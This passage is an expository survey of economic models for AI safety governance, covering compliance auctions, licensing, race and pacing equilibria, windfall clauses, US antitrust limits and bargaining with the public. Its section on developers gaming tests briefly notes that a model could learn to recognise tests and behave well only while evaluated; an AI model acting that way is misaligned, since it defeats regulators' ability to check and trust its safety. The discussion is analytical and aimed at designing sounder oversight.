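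The regulator first announces a minimum compliance score and a reward, such as a tax credit or faster review. Each developer decides how much to spend on compliance and submits its model. The regulator rejects models below the minimum and pairs the rest at random. Both developers in a pair may release their models, and the one with the higher score also gets the reward. This is an all-pay auction, because the loser can't recover what it spent on compliance.

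With only a minimum standard, a developer that cares only about profit spends just enough to pass. Bornstein and colleagues derive equilibria in which participating developers exceed the minimum.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose a release is valuable enough for every developer to enter, and the reward is worth w million dollars to a developer, with w uniform between 0 and 100. If developers with higher values spend more, a developer beats its randomly chosen opponent with probability w/100. In equilibrium, its spending above the minimum, in millions of dollars, is

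w² / 200.

A developer that values the reward at $60 million spends an extra $18 million. If it spent as much as a developer with a slightly higher value, the added spending would cancel out the gain from its better chance of winning. The average developer spends about $17 million more than it would under the minimum standard alone.

Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction in their experiments raised compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with simpler regulatory mechanisms. Participation can rise because the possible reward attracts some developers that would otherwise find the minimum too expensive.

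The theory assumes that the developer's own tests and the regulator's use data from the same distribution, so that the developer can predict its score, and that a higher score always costs more to achieve. The regulator also has to combine all the risks into one score, so a good result in one area can again make up for a bad result in another.

The small number of frontier developers could cause further problems. Six developers would form only three pairs, and a developer that knew it was far behind might do no more than the minimum. The developers could also agree not to exceed the minimum. Faster review seems a poor reward for frontier models because it gives the regulator less time to check whether the high score was deserved.

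### A safety floor for only some firms

A uniform standard is simpler than any of these designs. Every developer must reach the same level of safety, so the regulator doesn't need to learn their costs or beliefs to apply it. However, it makes no allowance for developers whose compliance costs are much higher than others'. Bornstein and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Jagadeesan and colleagues that would treat newer companies more leniently to help them enter the market, but consider it unrealistic.

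A standard can also reduce safety if it applies to the wrong firms. Bornstein and colleagues cite a 2025 model by Laufer and colleagues, in which one company creates a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. A weak minimum safety standard that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe, while regulating both companies can make it safer.

Suppose, for example, that the creator can spend $30 million to add 6 units of safety, and the specialist always finds it worthwhile to add 2 more. The creator earns $6 million for each unit in the final product, because customers pay more for a safer one. With no regulation, the creator earns 8 × 6 − 30 = $18 million if it invests and 2 × 6 = $12 million if it doesn't, so it invests and the product has 8 units of safety.

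Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to have at least 5 units of safety. If the creator does nothing, the specialist must add all 5, and the creator earns $30 million without spending anything. As long as the specialist can still make a profit, the creator stops investing and safety falls from 8 units to 5. A floor of 8 units would prevent the fall if the specialist could afford to meet it. Requiring the creator to provide its 6 units would also prevent it, and would leave the work with the company that can do it more cheaply.

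This is a reason to regulate frontier developers directly, as well as the hospitals, banks and software companies that use their models. It applies most strongly to safeguards that only the original developer can build well. If a hospital could fix a fault as cheaply as the developer, it would matter less which of them had to.

### When developers game the tests

Singh and colleagues' licence design discourages repeated submissions of non-compliant models, because a provider loses money on average each time it enters one. It also handles mixtures if the regulator prohibits them. It cannot handle a model that behaves well only during testing. A developer could train its model on likely test questions, or the model could learn to recognise tests. The evidence would then look compliant even though the model's behaviour in use was not.

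The auction is probably the most vulnerable to this kind of gaming because it rewards the developer with the highest score. A developer that finds it cheaper to improve its score than its safety will do that, and a larger reward would then lead it to spend more on passing tests.

Secret tests that change often would help, especially if someone other than the developer ran them, such as a public agency or one of the government-licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose in *Regulatory Markets*. Singh and colleagues also let the regulator update a licence using evidence from continuous monitoring of a deployed service. This evidence would be harder to fake, because the developer's model would have to behave well for real users.

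The two-stage licence has a similar advantage if the trial involves ordinary use. But the design assumes that everyone sees the first-stage results, so the regulator would have to stop the developer from choosing only cautious users or leaving bad incidents out of the results.

A trial can miss rare harms even if nobody cheats. Suppose a model causes a serious incident for one user in 10 million. A trial with 250,000 users would have about a 97.5% chance of finding no incidents, yet a release to 100 million people would cause ten on average. Criminals might also wait for the wider release before trying to misuse the model. Expert testers who look for dangerous behaviour are better suited to finding such problems than a larger sample of ordinary users.

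### When a release cannot be undone

The value of the two-stage licence depends on being able to withdraw the model. Guerreiro and colleagues also consider a first release that cannot be reversed. Learning from that release is useless, so the regulator should skip the trial and decide from its initial estimate, permitting the release if it expects the benefits to exceed the harm and forbidding it otherwise.

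Two earlier models show why reversibility matters. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found in 2024 that delaying adoption is worthwhile if people learn about the risk of disaster simply as time passes. Gans found in the same year that faster adoption can be better if people learn about harm by using the technology and can reverse course.

Designs based on money also become weaker, because taking away a developer's earnings doesn't repair permanent damage and an entry fee deters only providers that know their models are unsafe. With a $250 million cap, the regulator could cut the false-pass rate from 6% to 0.1% and still deter those providers with a fee of $250,000. An honest but mistaken provider would then be much less likely to pass the test with an unsafe model, but a test that strict might also reject many safe models.

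A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access, but once it has published the weights, other people can keep copies. A regulator could therefore require a period of limited access on the developer's servers before deciding whether to allow publication. It could also let the number of users increase in steps. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025), who find that limits that change over time work well when regulators are unsure how firms learn.

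Even limited access can cause permanent harm if someone steals the weights or uses the model to design a dangerous pathogen. To prevent such harm, the regulator has to rely on tests run before any outsider can use the model. These are the tests a developer can most easily manipulate, unless independent testers run them.

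## Agreements that developers must enforce on one another

If developer B pays developer A $500 million to delay a release and A releases anyway, B needs a court to get its money back. If developers promise each other to slow down, a court may not be able to enforce the promise. A judge would struggle to decide whether a company had trained a model too quickly, the companies may be in different countries, and in the United States the promise may be illegal. Without a court to enforce it, the agreement lasts only as long as each developer does better by keeping it than by breaking it.

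*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out when two profit-maximising firms will hold back because they fear a disaster that would ruin them both.

### Two firms that can race or hold back

In the model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). A firm's capability is its accumulated progress, and the capability frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of safety research or the readiness of public institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one.

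A disaster cannot happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time) stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further ahead. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing models stay above the threshold until safety catches up.

A firm's profits grow at a rate of α times its own speed minus β times its rival's speed, where α is larger than β. Both firms discount future profits at rate r.

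Suppose the firms start level at the threshold. If both pace, which means moving at speed g so that they stay exactly on the threshold, their profits grow at g(α − β) without any risk. For each dollar of its initial profit flow, a firm's future profits are worth

1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race forever, profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end them. Their value is

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

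Here λ is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as it has under the actual hazard. Under the two formulas, pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β).

### When restraint lasts without a contract

Below this cutoff, the firms can't sustain permanent pacing. A firm that races forever gets at least the racing value whatever its rival does. The rival can't move faster than a racing firm, so the frontier and the danger are the same as if both raced, and the firm's profits are at least as high. If racing is worth more than pacing, either firm will break an agreement to pace.

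The other cutoff is (1 − g)α. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead, at the threshold, and its rival will race whatever happens. By slowing to g for a short time, the leader gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α but avoids the hazard. The rival's speed is the same either way, so β doesn't affect the cutoff. Above this cutoff, the leader gains from slowing down even though its rival keeps racing, so permanent racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium.

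| Effective hazard | Outcome | Range if α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not | Below 0.5 |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both equilibria | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not | Above 1 |

The cutoffs are (1 − g)β apart. The more a firm loses from its rival's progress, the wider the range in which the two firms could pace but may end up racing.

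Fudenberg and Koh give an example with the values in the table, a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9. The unit of time is arbitrary, but if it is ten years, the firms discount profits at 30% a year, and profits grow by about 10% a year when both race and 5% when both pace. Per dollar of initial profit flow, each firm is worth 0.4 if both pace and 0.3448 if both race, so racing costs each firm about 14% of its value. The hazard in this example rises steadily with the distance from the threshold and implies about an 80% chance of disaster within ten years of racing, yet racing is still an equilibrium.

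### Slowing down alone

To see why, suppose one firm is at the threshold with a capability of 0.20 and its rival is at 0.10. The leader considers slowing to g until the rival catches up, which takes 0.2 units of time, or two years. During those two years, the leader's progress raises its profits by as much as the rival's progress lowers them, so its profits stay flat and are worth 0.1504.

If the rival keeps racing after it catches up, the leader has to race too. The leader's profits from then on are worth 0.3448 at that date, or 0.1892 when discounted to the start. Slowing down, which trades the leader's lead for two safe years, is therefore worth 0.3396 in total, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing at once.

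If the rival would instead pace after catching up, the later profits would be worth 0.4 at that date, and the slowdown would be worth about 0.370. The leader therefore gains about 7% or loses 1.5% by slowing down first, depending on whether it expects its rival to pace two years later. So a developer's refusal to slow down alone is weak evidence that it would refuse to slow down with others.

In the pacing equilibrium, the firm behind races until it catches up, and the leader eventually waits for it, giving up its advantage. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, the leader will refuse to wait, because waiting would take too long and be dangerous in the meantime. An agreement is therefore easier to sustain if it starts early.

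Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress and more patient firms favour pacing. For example, if the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, raising g, the rate of safety progress, from 1/2 to 3/4 lowers the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. If the hazard rises gradually from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

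A higher hazard also favours pacing, so reducing the hazard can lead firms to race. If better emergency defences halved the effective hazard in the example, from 0.9 to 0.45, it would fall below the lower cutoff, and two firms that had been pacing safely would start to race. Such defences could still be worth having, especially if the firms were already racing, but their effect on the firms' behaviour could cancel part of the benefit.

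The firms can also base their behaviour on the whole history of the race. For example, each can pace until the other departs from the agreement and then race forever. As long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat sustains pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing, so it doesn't extend the range in which pacing is possible. But Fudenberg and Koh show that, if r plus the hazard is less than α, both firms can earn more by taking turns to develop above the threshold than by pacing. The most profitable form of cooperation may therefore not be the safest.

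### How long a model can stay hidden

The results so far assume that each firm can always see its rival's capability. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each firm sees only its rival's deployed models, and firms deploy each model a fixed time L after building it. A firm that breaks the agreement can then race for a period L before its rival notices, and build a lead of (1 − g)L that the rival can never close.

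If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9 and the other values are as before, the value of secretly starting to race is

0.4167 − 0.0718e^(−2.4L).

This equals the value of pacing, 0.4, when L is about 0.61. If one unit of time is ten years, the firms can sustain pacing as long as models stay hidden for no more than about six years. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to about ten and a half months, so a one-year lag that was harmless in the first case would ruin the agreement. Below the lower cutoff, the firms cannot sustain pacing however short the lag is, and above the upper cutoff, they can sustain it with any lag.

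Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator working inside the company. This differs from disclosure to a licensing authority because rivals themselves must learn about the progress soon enough to respond.

The model covers tacit restraint, in which firms respond to one another's behaviour without a contract. It has only two firms, no payments between them and no private types. Both firms agree on the hazard, which may be the model's least realistic assumption given how far experts disagree about the dangers of AI. If one firm put the effective hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.4, the second would expect to gain by racing and would not keep to a slower pace. The firms also care about disaster only because it would end their profits, so they ignore harm to the public.

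### Races with more developers

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a race among any number of firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. When more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

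If there are more than a critical number of firms, they all race, even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains that a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by someone else, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar trap in a model of when firms deploy AGI, and calls it the "suicide region". A simple example uses that model's payoffs as Kapelko restates them. Suppose AGI would be worth $30 billion, with 80% going to the first firm to deploy and 20% to the second. Deploying first costs $10 billion. There is a 10% chance of a disaster, which would cost each firm $200 billion and leave no prize. On average, the first firm loses $8.4 billion and the second loses $14.6 billion. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, but each would rather be first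 than second.

The two race models give different advice about slowing down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can benefit from a credible commitment to invest more in safety and move more slowly, because its competitors respond by slowing down too. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader that slows down against a rival committed to racing loses its lead. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues take the commitment as given and have each firm choose once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed at any time, so a promise is credible only if keeping it stays profitable. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is more realistic because frontier developers revise their plans often, though a developer could make its promise more credible by giving up something it can't easily recover, such as a contract for computing power.

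Giving each firm more resources makes AGI safer as well as faster to arrive if the number of firms is below the critical number, but more dangerous if it is above. A deal to pool computing power could therefore have opposite effects on safety in a market of three developers and a market of ten. The abstract of *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* doesn't give the critical number, which would depend on how much the firms believed they had to gain and lose.

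### Sharing the winnings

Developers would have less reason to race if losing cost them less. In the example of the $30 billion prize, guaranteeing the second firm 40% instead of 20% would reduce its average loss to $9.2 billion and raise the first firm's to $13.8 billion, so neither would want to go first.

A windfall clause works similarly. Developers promise that whoever makes extremely large profits from AI will give away a large share of them. Bova, Müller and Harack, in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add this promise to an earlier race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each firm has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if that firm wins. Safety slows a firm down, so the firm with the highest capability minus safety wins.

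Suppose each firm considers a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster, and the leader's capability is 0.2 above that of the next firm. In equilibrium, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Now suppose the firms agree that the winner will donate 68% of the prize, and each values a donated dollar at 70 cents. The gap between winning and losing shrinks enough for the leader to choose full safety. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to about 0.80 of the prize, because it gains more from eliminating the risk of disaster than it loses by donating.

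The firms could also sign before they know who is ahead. With two firms whose capabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the average risk of disaster is 23% without a clause. A pledge to donate everything would remove that risk, and both firms would gain from it if they valued a donated dollar at more than about 58 cents. With five firms, the risk without a clause rises to 45% and the threshold falls to about 33 cents. Bova and colleagues find that more dangerous races generally make firms more willing to sign.

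The clause proposed by Bova and colleagues takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm can stay out and still benefit from a safer race, but any one firm can block it. They leave out the case in which firms know only their own capabilities when they sign, because a firm's pledge would then reveal something about its position. A developer that thought it was far ahead might refuse, and its refusal could alarm the others.

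A windfall clause doesn't require anyone to monitor how quickly developers work, because it depends only on profits. But the payment falls due when the winner is most powerful. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be able to disrupt legal proceedings and keep the money. If its rivals expect this, they have no reason to slow down, and the clause fails before anyone has won. The clause would be more credible if developers handed over shares or other claims on future profits in advance, although a sufficiently powerful winner could ignore those too.

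### Paying an intermediary

Kapelko's 2026 preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, proposes an intermediary that matches developers who could gain by sharing computing power, data or research. The intermediary would handle negotiation and verification, charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on safety research. Participation would be voluntary.

Suppose a deal is worth $200 million to two developers together, but arranging it themselves would cost $250 million. If an intermediary arranges it for $60 million, the pair gains $140 million. In general, developers will use the intermediary if its fee is less than both what the deal is worth to them and the cost of arranging it themselves.

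Once they have worked together, the two developers might leave out the intermediary next time and each save the $30 million fee. Kapelko proposes excluding developers that do this from later deals. If each expects one deal a year, worth $70 million after the fee, and values each year's profits at 90% of the previous year's, exclusion would cost each developer $630 million. This probably overstates the penalty, because two developers that already have a way to cooperate could keep doing so after being excluded and would lose only their deals with others.

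The scheme doesn't require anyone to slow down. Sharing resources would bring dangerous models sooner, so Kapelko sets the fee equal to the expected harm from this acceleration and relies on the research it funds to offset that harm. He proves that this research can close the suicide region in finite time, provided that it adds little to capabilities.

The result fails if too much of the research speeds up capabilities, and arranging more deals doesn't fix this. In a stricter version of the model, any such leakage eventually makes adding deals harmful. With four times as many deals, the fund would reach its safety goal in about half the time, but once leakage drives most of the progress, the leading developer would be ready to deploy in about a quarter of the time.

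This is a serious weakness because much safety research also helps developers build better products. Kapelko would fund only projects whose results have a low correlation with general capabilities, but he acknowledges that researchers have no accepted way to tell which projects meet this standard in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. An intermediary that arranged safety tests or delays instead of sharing resources would partly avoid this problem, but developers would have less reason to pay for it.

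### What developers promised in 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on developers to "pace the frontier" so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

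Such statements don't reliably show whether the developers would keep an agreement. Between the two cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing to racing, so a developer could sincerely support a joint slowdown while racing as fast as it can. Bueno de Mesquita similarly suggests that developers that call for regulation may want common rules because such rules would relieve the pressure to cut corners on safety.

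Public support could still change the outcome between the cutoffs, where a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. A public promise to slow down if others do may change that expectation. Below the lower cutoff, the promise would have no effect. Nobody outside the companies can be sure which case applies, and the companies may not know either.

The most concrete promise concerned monitoring. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on pace, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. These proposals and pledges did not set a pace, and the voluntary White House accord later that month dealt with internal controls and auditors. No public agreement on a common pace appears to have followed by early October 2026.

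Starting with evaluators makes sense if hidden progress is the main obstacle, because their reports could help rivals notice a violation sooner, but only if the rivals receive the findings. An evaluator who reports only to the host company's board might make that company safer without reassuring anyone else. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only public ones, so the tests revealed little about what either company was developing internally.

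Earlier unilateral promises have not been very strong. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that stopping alone would not help if rivals carried on. That is close to the reasoning of the leader who earns 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the charter doesn't define which projects would qualify or how close they would have to be. This makes it hard for rivals to tell when OpenAI has broken the promise, and therefore to punish it.

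There are also more than two frontier developers, and the leaders Fudenberg and Koh name all run American companies. If two developers kept to an agreed pace while a third raced, the frontier would keep moving and the danger would remain. The two would then have to choose between abandoning their agreement and accepting a permanent disadvantage, as they would if a single rival had broken it.

### Limits under US antitrust law

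Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually apply one of two tests. Under the "rule of reason", they weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they normally treat agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal "per se", without examining each agreement's effects. A promise between developers to delay models could count as a restriction of output.

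Felstead applies these rules to a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause work on a type of model after one of them finds dangerous capabilities. The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause.

| Arrangement | What developers do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
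| Contract | They agree to pause if any party's model fails outside tests | Considerable, because courts may see a restriction of output |
| Shared auditor | Each separately promises the same auditor to pause if any developer's model fails | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help their defence |
| Legal requirement | They pause because a law or regulator requires it | None |

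The basic deal in the two-developer example looks at least as risky as the contract in the table. B pays A, a competitor, to keep a product off the market, and B may win some of A's customers as a result. A court might refuse to enforce the deal, and A could then take the money and release the product anyway. The Coase theorem assumes that the parties can trade their rights freely, but US law may not allow this trade between rivals. A licensing authority could order the same delay without creating any antitrust problem for A.

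The law is more favourable to joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act directs courts to apply the rule of reason to contracts for joint research and testing. Participants who notify the authorities can limit their liability to actual damages, instead of three times that amount. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the sale or supply of products, so it probably wouldn't cover a pause. Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to specific dangers. Without such limits, developers could use safety as an excuse to hold back products and raise prices.

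Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most safety collaboration, such as joint testing and sharing incident reports. Uncertainty may still deter developers, since private parties as well as government agencies can sue. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described some arrangements as presumptively safe. Those provisions would have been of little use to frontier developers anyway, because they covered groups with no more than 20% of a market, or research ventures that faced at least three independent competitors. Developers can still ask the Department of Justice to review a proposed agreement in advance, but its answer wouldn't necessarily prevent a private lawsuit.

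The tacit restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe is legally safer, because US courts don't treat firms' independent responses to one another as an agreement. But it requires developers to know what their rivals are building, and Felstead warns that sharing details of unreleased models or planned release dates can itself attract antitrust scrutiny. An embedded evaluator could reduce this risk by publishing only a model's broad level of capability. Rivals would then learn whether a developer was keeping to the agreed pace, without learning what it planned to sell or when.

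## People who bear the risk but take no part in the bargain

Developers that enforce an agreement on one another still bargain only over their own gains and losses. In the two-developer example, A delays its release only when v is at least c + 1/4. The outside harm h, the loss to the public that a delay prevents, does not affect that condition. If a delay would cost A $300 million, spare B $200 million and spare the public $2 billion, A releases, as it would if the delay spared the public $20 billion. Once h exceeds $1 billion, a delay is always worthwhile, yet A delays only 28% of the time.

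Bargaining can even leave the public worse off. If A may release freely, deals help the public, because A would never wait without one. But if B may block the release, A can't release without a deal, and bargaining lets A pay for B's consent 28% of the time. B's block also protected the public, who get none of the payment when B gives it up.

### Why the public can't simply join the talks

The people at risk could offer A money too, if they could agree on who pays what. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement, where each person privately knows what a yes is worth to them. Under very mild conditions and with independent values, they prove that the probability of an efficient yes falls to zero as the number of people grows. They also give an example in which this happens even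 though everyone knows a yes would be efficient.

The effect can appear in small groups. Suppose A's cost from a delay is $30 for each person affected, and everyone knows this. Each person's benefit from the delay is uniformly distributed between $0 and $100, and only that person knows it. Nobody takes part if they expect to lose. The table shows the best that any voluntary procedure can do, even if the payments need to cover A's cost only on average.

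| People affected | Chance that a delay is worthwhile | Highest possible chance of a delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 99% | 12.5% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | Less than one in a million |

A can ask one person for $30, but when there are 100 people, a single person's answer almost never changes the outcome. If a delay were nearly certain, someone who would gain $80 could claim to gain nothing, pay nothing and still get the delay. The procedure therefore can't charge that person much more than it charges people who really gain nothing, so it raises far less than $30 per person.

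The same problem arises in reverse if each person may block the release and A must buy everyone's consent. Each person then has a reason to exaggerate their loss. The table gives the chances of a release, instead of a delay, if the release is worth $70 per person to A and each person's loss is uniformly distributed between zero and $100. When the public is large, whichever side starts with the right to decide almost always keeps it.

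A government could tax each person $30 and buy the delay. It would only need to know that the average benefit is above $30, which a survey might show, though the 30% of people who gain less than $30 would be worse off. Compulsion raised the expected gain only from $141 million to $167 million for A and B alone, but with many people nearly all of the gain depends on it.

People's stakes are correlated because they all depend partly on how dangerous A's model is. This makes the average stake easier to estimate, but it doesn't by itself make anyone willing to pay.

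### Staying out while others pay

Like private information, voluntary participation can be an obstacle to an efficient bargain. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that in a truly voluntary agreement, each party first decides whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain. In their simple model of a public good, the outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient one.

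*The Possibility of Efficient Provision of a Public Good in Voluntary Participation Games* (Shinohara, 2007) gives a three-party example that fits a delay well. Suppose the delay costs A $1 billion and saves each of three rivals $750 million, and all these figures are public. If all three rivals join the bargain, each pays about $333 million. If one stays out, the other two will still pay $500 million each, because that leaves each of them $250 million better off, and the one outside keeps its full $750 million. Nobody joining is also an equilibrium, since no rival would pay $1 billion alone.

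Every rival would like to be the one that stays out. If they can't agree on which one it will be, there is an equilibrium in which each joins with 60% probability and A delays about 65% of the time. If the same total stake is split among six rivals, with $375 million each, at least three must join to pay for the delay. Each then joins only 14% of the time, and A delays less than 4% of the time. Dixit and Olson's general finding for equilibria of this kind, as Healy (2007) summarises it, is that efficiency becomes less likely as the number of parties grows.

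In the laboratory experiments in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson's theory predicts, particularly when there were more players.

The rivals could agree that the deal is void unless all of them sign, as in the windfall clause of Bova and colleagues. But if one refused, the other two would still gain $250 million each from a new deal without it, so the one that refused would have little reason to believe that they would give up on a deal.

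A pause works slightly differently, because each developer contributes by holding back its own models. In a hypothetical group of five developers, each loses $200 million by pausing, but each pause saves every developer in the group, including the one that pauses, $60 million. If all five pause, each gains a net $100 million. If one declines, the other four still gain a net $40 million each, so they go ahead with the pause, and the one that declined gains $240 million.

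The developer outside the pause would probably also take customers from the others. If it took $50 million in sales from each of the four, they would lose $10 million apiece by pausing and would call off the pause. This makes the full agreement more stable, because a developer that refuses can no longer count on the others to pause. But it also lets one developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated stop all five from pausing.

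*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives an example in which free riding prevents an efficient bargain even though the free rider can be excluded from the benefit. It answers the objection, which a defender of the Coase theorem could raise, that the problem comes from incomplete rights. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20. If they bought the good one together, each family would gain 8. But if one family refuses to contribute, the other does best to buy the poor cable and sell access to it for 10. The family that refused then gains 10 instead of 8, and the buyer gains 5. Two developers that needed a shared testing centre could end up with a poor one for the same reason.

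Ellingsen and Paltseva's later paper, *Confining the Coase Theorem*, models the negotiation differently and is more favourable to small deals. They find that two parties always reach an efficient outcome, but that inefficiency is sometimes unavoidable when there are more than two and participation is voluntary. They add that free-riding can be avoided if individuals do not own all their actions. For AI, that could mean denying developers an unconditional right to release models. A developer that needed permission anyway would gain much less by staying out of a pause.

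### A parallel case: agreements to limit automation

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) studies another harm that firms do to each other. A firm that replaces workers with AI saves their wages, but those workers then spend less, which reduces the sales of every firm in the sector. The paper argues that private deals can't solve this problem even when negotiation costs nothing.

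In one of their illustrations of the trap, with the wage for each task scaled to $100, AI does a task for $30, so automating it saves $70. The displaced worker replaces 30% of the lost income elsewhere and would have spent half of the remaining $70 in the sector, so the sector loses $35 in sales. With seven firms, each bears only $5 of that loss. The cost of integrating each additional task rises steadily from zero to $100 as automation spreads. Each firm therefore automates 65% of its tasks, stopping when the integration cost reaches $65, which is the $70 saving minus its $5 share of the lost sales. The seven firms together would earn most by stopping at 35%.

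A group of firms that maximises its joint profit counts only the sales its own members lose. If four of the seven firms agree, they automate 50% of their tasks and the others stay at 65%. Only an agreement among all seven lowers automation to 35%, but each firm would rather stay out of it. Compared with no automation, a firm gains about $6.10 per task if all seven cooperate, but about $9.10 if it stays out while the other six cooperate. The largest group that no member would gain by leaving has three firms, and it cuts average automation only from 65% to 61%.

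Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give four reasons why the full group won't form:

- A firm gains by breaking a voluntary agreement whatever the others do.
- Each firm spreads its harm thinly over many rivals.
- Rivals can't observe or verify how much a firm automates.
- Automation is hard to reverse, so punishing a firm afterwards doesn't undo the damage.

They conclude that the basic obstacle is incentives, not transaction costs. This is a little unfair to Coase, who counts checking that the other side complies as a transaction cost. If all seven firms signed a contract that a court could enforce, they would reach 35%. The argument is strong against unenforceable promises and agreements that firms can stay out of.

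Some of it applies to AI safety. A developer bears only part of the damage an accident does to its industry, rivals can't easily see what it does with unreleased models, and nobody can recall published weights. Partial agreements may achieve even less on safety than on automation. If four firms automate less, the total loss of sales falls. But if the danger depends on the most capable model, four developers achieve little by slowing down while a fifth keeps going.

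The claim that a firm always gains by breaking the agreement applies less readily to frontier developers. In the automation model, a firm's best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race it can, so restraint sometimes lasts without a contract. There are also few frontier developers, and they can see each other's public launches. An agreement to delay launches therefore has better prospects than one to limit automation across a whole economy.

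In the automation model, restraint by all seven firms raises both profits and workers' incomes, but the firms would still automate more than is good for workers. With the same numbers, they would choose 35% automation, while a planner who gave a dollar of wages the same weight as a dollar of profit would allow none. A complete agreement among AI developers would likewise leave out h, which for severe accidents could be many times larger than anything the developers stand to lose.

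### When an agreement protects incumbents

Leaving out the public can also lead to too many delays. B may want A to wait because A's model would take B's customers. Suppose a delay costs A $400 million and is worth $700 million to B, of which $600 million is profit that B keeps because a cheaper rival is late. The delay is worth more to B than it costs A, so the condition for a deal is met. But if customers would have saved $500 million by using A's model at once, and the delay spares the public only $50 million in accidents, the net loss to everyone is $150 million. Here h should be the net effect on customers and the public, minus $450 million, which A and B leave out of their bargain just as they would a large positive h.

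Incumbents could also use a safety agreement to keep out new firms. They might share test results and incident reports only with members, or persuade cloud companies to serve only developers that hold a certificate. A certificate that costs $50 million is a minor expense for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but it could put a start-up with $40 million out of business. Antitrust law limits such agreements, but courts would struggle to tell a necessary test from an unnecessarily expensive one.

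The safety argument for having fewer developers isn't always a pretext. In the automation model, over-automation grows with the number of firms, and a monopolist would account for the whole loss of sales. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that a race with more firms is more dangerous. But a monopolist would still ignore h and could charge higher prices. An agreement is easier to defend if any newcomer that passes the same tests may join, an independent body sets the tests, and members stay free to compete on price.

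### Customers and bystanders

A bank that buys access to a model can ask for safeguards in its contract and refuse to pay if it doesn't get them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for more safety training.

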